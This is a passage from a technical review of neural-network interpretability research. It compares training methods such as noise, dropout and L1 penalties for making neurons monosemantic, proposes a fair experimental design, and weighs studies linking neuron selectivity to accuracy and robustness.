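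The dropout and decorrelation results suggest that low redundancy is a poor target for someone who wants neurons with one meaning. Dropout made the VGG neurons both clearer and more redundant, while the language model's neurons became more polysemantic when decorrelation made them less alike. Input noise also discourages neurons that are active together from responding to the same noise, but a fall in correlation would not by itself show that these neurons had become easier to interpret.

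### How the methods compare

The table compares the main methods, with the evidence limited to what researchers found out about neurons or connections.

| Method | What it changes | What to tune | Side effects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | Adds random values to the inputs | Strength and duration | Dead neurons and lower accuracy in some deep networks | Bricken and colleagues found sparser activity and edge detectors, but did not score interpretability |
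| Label noise | Replaces some correct answers | Share of wrong labels | Smaller weights | Cornacchia and colleagues found sparser activity, more concentrated on particular digits |
| Gaussian activation noise | Adds random values between layers | Strength and location | Rewards copies | Pearce and colleagues saw no effect in small digit classifiers |
| Dropout | Sets random neurons to zero | Rate and location | More redundancy | Clearer neurons in two of Dreyer and colleagues' four networks; fewer concept detectors in an AlexNet layer |
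| L1 penalty | Adds the activations to the loss | Coefficient | Dead neurons and smaller activations | Clearer neurons in all four of the same networks; little effect on TinyStories |
| Top-k activation | Keeps only the largest activations | Number kept | Dead neurons; same limit on every input | Less polysemantic neurons on TinyStories, in one run |
| Sparse weights | Removes most connections | Number of connections | Very slow training | Smaller circuits and clearer connections; no scores for a random sample of neurons |
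| Negative initial biases | Starts neurons far below their thresholds | Starting value and decay | Slower training | Monosemantic neurons in toy networks, about as many as with L1 |

Noise has a practical advantage over L1 because researchers can remove it before training ends. The network can then finish by minimising the ordinary loss, as it can with negative initial biases. An L1 penalty usually stays until the end. Researchers could remove it early too, but none of the experiments above tested whether the neurons would then remain clear.

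### Designing a fair test

A fair test would train one architecture in seven ways: no intervention, input noise, activation noise, dropout, L1, top-k, and dropout combined with L1. The combination is worth including because dropout seems to encourage copies and L1 may leave fewer of them. Each method should have the same training data, augmentation, weight decay and number of steps. Researchers could also start every method from the same sets of random weights, so that a lucky start wouldn't favor one method. An image classifier and a language model would be reasonable test cases, since most evidence on individual neurons comes from image classifiers.

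#### Equal task loss

The methods should have the same error on new data, leaving out the penalty itself. Otherwise, the comparison could reward whichever method the researchers applied most strongly. Suppose they train with two strengths of dropout and two strengths of L1:

| Method | Task loss | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak dropout | 2.02 | 0.47 |
| Strong dropout | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| Weak L1 | 2.04 | 0.46 |
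| Strong L1 | 2.10 | 0.52 |

Drawing a straight line between each method's two results gives a clarity of 0.50 for dropout and 0.47 for L1 at a loss of 2.05, so dropout would be the better choice for anyone who could accept that loss. Comparing only the strong settings would miss this, because L1 gave slightly clearer neurons there. Researchers should therefore test several strengths of each method and compare the resulting curves.

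A second comparison could match the share of active neurons instead of the loss. If L1 and top-k gave equally interpretable neurons when 5% were active, the interpretability would probably come from sparsity itself. If one method still gave more interpretable neurons, the way it produces sparsity would matter.

#### Noise switched off

The researchers should switch off all noise before measuring the loss or the neurons. With 40% dropout still on, each of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly would have a 40% chance of producing no activation and being left out of the neuron's list of top examples.

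Gaussian noise could do even more damage. Suppose a neuron should be inactive on 50,000 images, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to its activation. The noise would exceed 3.1 on about 50 of these images. These unrelated images could fill a list of the neuron's top 50 examples unless its real activations are larger. The neuron would then look uninterpretable because of the measurement, regardless of how training had affected it.

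Top-k is different because it is part of the network's design, so it should stay on. For the noisy networks, it would also be useful to compare training with noise throughout to training that ends without it. Bricken and colleagues found that most of their networks stayed sparse after the noise was removed, but they did not check whether the neurons kept the same meanings.

#### Counting neurons and choosing measures

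Besides the average score, the researchers should count the dead neurons and the clear ones. They should define a dead neuron the same way for every network, preferably by its activations rather than its influence. To measure redundancy, they could sample the same number of live neurons from every network, so that a network with fewer live neurons would not automatically score lower.

No single measure would be enough. A reasonable set would include the following.

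- Clarity, calculated with two different embedding models.
- Predictions of a neuron's activations from a description, including weak activations as well as strong ones.
- An intruder task for people who don't know which network each neuron comes from.
- A test of what each neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap check their interpretations of outputs by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

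The output test would cover neurons like the one for "John", whose outputs are easier to understand than their inputs.

The test also needs a network with random weights as a null model. Comparing neurons with random directions in the same layer, a baseline Tigges and colleagues also use, would show whether a method aligned meanings with individual neurons. If the random directions became more interpretable by as much as the neurons did, the method would have changed what the layer represents without favoring its neurons over other directions.

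#### How many training runs?

Neurons from one network share the same starting weights and training history, so 500 neurons from a single run are not 500 independent tests of a method. The researchers therefore need to compare averages across separate runs. If clarity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Eight runs per method reduce the standard error to 0.75 points, enough to detect a difference of two or three points.

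Testing six interventions at five strengths with eight runs each would take 240 runs. A plan that needs fewer runs is to do two at each strength, estimate which setting of each intervention gives the target loss, and then do eight new runs at that setting. That takes 60 + 48 = 108 runs, plus eight for the ordinary network. The new runs also reduce the risk of choosing a setting that did well only by chance.

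## Do more interpretable neurons cost a network accuracy or make it more robust?

Comparing methods at equal task loss would show which one gives the clearest neurons, but not whether clear neurons help or hurt performance. Two studies improved networks by discouraging selective neurons, while two others reported gains from features closer to having one meaning. Each of the four used a substitute measure instead of scoring whether neurons had a single meaning, which partly explains why their results conflict.

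### Penalising class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained image classifiers with an extra term in the loss that could raise or lower class selectivity. For each filter, they compared the average activation on its preferred class, *μ*_max, with the average on all other classes, *μ*_rest:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

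The index is 0 for a neuron that is equally active on every class and 1 for a neuron that is active on only one. Averages of 3 and 1 give an index of 0.5. The loss was

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

where the bar is an average over the neurons in each layer and then over layers. A negative *α* discourages selectivity and a positive *α* rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting.

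A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet without the extra term had a mean selectivity index of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.6%. With *α* = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With *α* = −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Lowering selectivity did not improve the accuracy of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%.

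Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% for the ResNet-18 at *α* = 5. At *α* = 0.7, accuracy had already fallen even though most neurons were still active on at least 80% of inputs, so the result doesn't show that a sparsity penalty would have the same effect on accuracy.

Under the penalty, a network could keep its selectivity by moving it from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the network had lost some selectivity rather than just moving it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed.

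These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers don't need class-selective neurons, but weaker evidence about neurons with one meaning. Like the fur neuron in the earlier example, a curve detector has one meaning but a low class-selectivity index. If training forces early neurons to be class-selective, the network can't share such detectors between classes, and accuracy could suffer for that reason alone. Lowering the index could also favour general features that are easy to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos did not test this, and they caution that their results cover only convolutional networks trained to classify images.

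### Suppressing neurons that stand out

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models do better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They switched off neurons for French in Pythia language models of three sizes, and the loss on French text rose less in the larger models. But a larger model may have more neurons for French, so each one matters less.

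They wanted to find monosemantic neurons during training without labelled features, so they scored how far an activation *z* was from the neuron's average:

$$\phi = \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

*S*² is the variance of the neuron's past activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.49, so *φ* is 49 whenever the neuron is active. Like activation sparsity, *φ* doesn't depend on whether the inputs that activate the neuron have anything in common, so a rarely active polysemantic neuron would also score highly.

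When a neuron had a high score, their method replaced its activation with

$$z' = -z + (\bar z + z)_{\text{fixed}}$$

where training treats the part in brackets as a constant. If *z* is 7 and the mean is 1, the next layer receives −7 + 8 = 1, so it has to rely on other neurons. Suppose the loss would fall if this 1 were larger. Because of the minus sign, training reduces *z* from 7 towards 6. Simply subtracting a constant 6 would also pass on a 1, but training would then push *z* up towards 8.

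Wang and colleagues compared their method with this subtraction and with a version that replaced the activation with its mean and sent no gradient back. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on the GLUE set of language tasks, and three sizes of the image classifier Swin on ImageNet.

| Method | BERT, average score | Swin-T | Swin-S | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
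| Mean, no gradient | 79.6 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| Subtraction | 79.8 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| Reversed gradient | 80.2 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| Reversed gradient, tuned | 80.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 | 85.2 |

The gains are small. For BERT, over two-fifths of the improvement in the nine-score average comes from one score, for judging whether sentences are grammatical. The scores for ordinary BERT were taken from the original BERT paper rather than a new run. The tuned version was the best found in a search over how many neurons to suppress and how strongly. Its p-values against the ordinary networks were 0.02 for language, 0.07 for images and 0.06 for rainfall forecasting.

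The gains also don't track *φ*, the score the method targets. In a check on Swin-B, one training update with subtraction raised *φ* by an average of 0.044%, while the reversed gradient lowered it by 0.013%. Yet the two methods had the same accuracy on Swin-B and nearly the same on the smaller models. A simpler explanation is that training the next layer without a strong activation reduces overfitting, much as dropout does.

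### Decorrelating a language model's activations

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, challenged the idea that larger models are less monosemantic. They used an indirect measure based on the size of each neuron's incoming weights and its bias. By this measure, GPT-2 Large and XL were more monosemantic than GPT-2 Medium, but the still larger GPT-Neo-2.7B was less so. The Pythia models showed no consistent trend. Yan and colleagues point out that such models also differ in training, which makes comparisons unreliable.

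Yan and colleagues then looked at how a model changes after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model to favour the better of two answers. Their measure rose in the early layers of three GPT-2 models and fell in the later layers. In Llama 2, the activations for different inputs became less alike, which they also treat as a sign of monosemanticity. They therefore added a penalty on correlated activations to DPO and compared it with an L1 penalty, using GPT-3.5 to judge whether the answers met each test's criteria.

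| Llama-2-7B, answers meeting the criteria | DPO | DPO with L1 | DPO with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing toxic prompts acceptably | 44.0% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Reframing negative thoughts | 45.6% | 47.8% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 11.1% | 13.3% | 22.2% |

Across three models and these three tests, decorrelation beat plain DPO in all nine cases, while L1 beat it in five. These tests measure fine-tuned behaviour rather than general ability. For example, the judge in the toxicity test marked down answers that hedged too much. The results also varied considerably with the layer penalised.

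Yan and colleagues' argument is weak where it infers monosemantic neurons from decorrelation. They measured decorrelation by the cosine similarity between the activation vectors for different inputs. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change this similarity, so it can't distinguish neurons with one meaning from neurons that mix several. In the TinyStories experiment, a decorrelation penalty made neurons more polysemantic. Yan and colleagues also found that prominent neurons in the last layer promoted related words, such as "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked", but they list these words only for models trained with their penalty, not for plain DPO, so we can't tell from the words whether the penalty made the difference.

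### Features that tolerate wrong labels

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case that monosemantic features help. They first trained ResNet-18 networks without labels, using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and different vectors to different images. To get more monosemantic features, they either applied a ReLU to the network's output during this training, to keep the features from being negative, or trained a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary network's features and kept its 256 most active units.

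They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them, replacing some labels with random wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled images from 100 ImageNet classes.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A classifier can still learn when 90% of the labels are wrong, because each image has its correct label 10% of the time and any particular wrong label only about 0.9% of the time. The monosemantic features also did better when the researchers trained the classifier on clean images and tested it on images with added noise, and their advantage grew as the noise increased.

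Keeping the features non-negative also helped when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points when they used only 10% of the training images, and by up to 11.9 points when the training data had wrong labels. With few training images, the constraint lowered accuracy on those images but raised it on new ones, so it reduced overfitting.

However, the gains with frozen features can't depend on aligning meanings with single units, at least if the classifier learns by plain gradient descent from zero weights. If we rotated the features first, most units would have a mixture of meanings, but the classifier would learn correspondingly rotated weights and make exactly the same predictions, so it would tolerate wrong labels equally well. The benefit must come from something else the two methods changed, such as how far apart they place images of different classes.

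#### Does the theory explain the gain?

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on Elhage and colleagues' toy network. Two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are each absent 20% of the time and otherwise have a random strength between 0 and 1. The task is to say whether *x*₁ is larger. A monosemantic unit stores *x*₁, and a polysemantic one stores *x*₁ − *x*₂. They measure how well a unit separates the two answers by

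$$J = \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_0|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation for each answer. They prove that *J* is higher for the polysemantic unit with correct labels but higher for the monosemantic one when at least 25% of labels are wrong.

Doubling a unit's activations halves *J* without making the answers any harder to separate. Dividing the gap between the means by the typical standard deviation within a class avoids this problem. The table gives both measures, calculated from the paper's formulas.

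| Wrong labels | *J*, stores *x*₁ | *J*, stores *x*₁ − *x*₂ | Gap in standard deviations, *x*₁ | Gap in standard deviations, *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.20 | 10.16 | 1.58 | 2.76 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

With the corrected measure, the polysemantic unit still performs better at every noise level below 50%, which makes sense because the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ always gives the right answer. The theory therefore doesn't explain the gains. However, in a simulation with 40 features and 20 units, Zhang and colleagues found that networks without superposition performed worse on clean data but better with noise, so the effect may still be real.

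#### Fine-tuning a language model

For language models, Zhang and colleagues added ReLUs to the small module that LoRA trains alongside a model's fixed weights. This made roughly 40% of the module's activations zero. After fine-tuning to classify the sentiment of film reviews, Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 94.8% accuracy with the modified method and 92.8% with ordinary LoRA. Its average score on an automated safety measure, where lower is safer, was 3.5 with the modified method and 7.9 with ordinary LoRA. When the task was following instructions, the two methods' safety scores were almost the same, at 6.0 and 6.1. The researchers measured sparsity here but not what the module's units meant.

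### Why do the studies disagree?

Different definitions explain only part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues measured a unit's monosemanticity as the share of its activating inputs that belong to the most common class among them. This measure is close to class selectivity, which Leavitt and Morcos found harmful.

The two studies conflict less on accuracy than their titles suggest. With correct labels and the full training set, Zhang and colleagues' linear classifiers did no better on monosemantic features, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy was 1.7 points lower with the non-negative features. Monosemantic features improved accuracy when labels were wrong, training images were few or test images were noisy. Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy with correct labels and ordinary test images.

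The position of the neurons probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues changed the features that feed the classifier, which only need to separate the classes. Leavitt and Morcos changed neurons throughout the network, including early ones whose features many classes share. Position may not be the full explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied the term to only the first or last three layers.

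The studies also differ in how well they establish cause. Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity directly and measured the effect. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons are also experiments, but a ReLU or an autoencoder changes sparsity and scale as well as meaning. Some of their other evidence is only correlational. When 90% of the labels were wrong, the classifier did best on boathouses and worst on jeans. The most important unit for boathouses responded to a single class, while the one for jeans responded to several. But boathouses may look more distinctive, which would make them easier both to classify and to represent with a dedicated unit.

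### Does robustness show that noise makes neurons interpretable?

Zhang and colleagues' results don't show that training with noise produces interpretable neurons. They made the features more monosemantic first, and in the tests with frozen features, they added noise only to the classifier's labels or the test images. Even if monosemantic features always tolerated noise, a network could learn to tolerate it in other ways, such as averaging over many redundant neurons. Klindt and colleagues' correlation between robustness and interpretability has the same limitation.

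However, in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos found that networks trained to have neurons less selective for classes were more robust to naturalistic corruptions of Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained to have more selective neurons were less robust. Training with noise could therefore make a network robust while making its neurons less selective, although less selective neurons aren't necessarily harder to interpret.

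Against adversarial attacks, which alter an image specifically to mislead the network, higher selectivity instead made networks more robust. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) suggests that this is because units in low-selectivity networks take part more consistently across inputs, which gives an attacker more to exploit. Since the relationship between selectivity and robustness reverses with the type of disturbance, researchers who train with noise can't use robustness as a substitute for scoring the neurons themselves.
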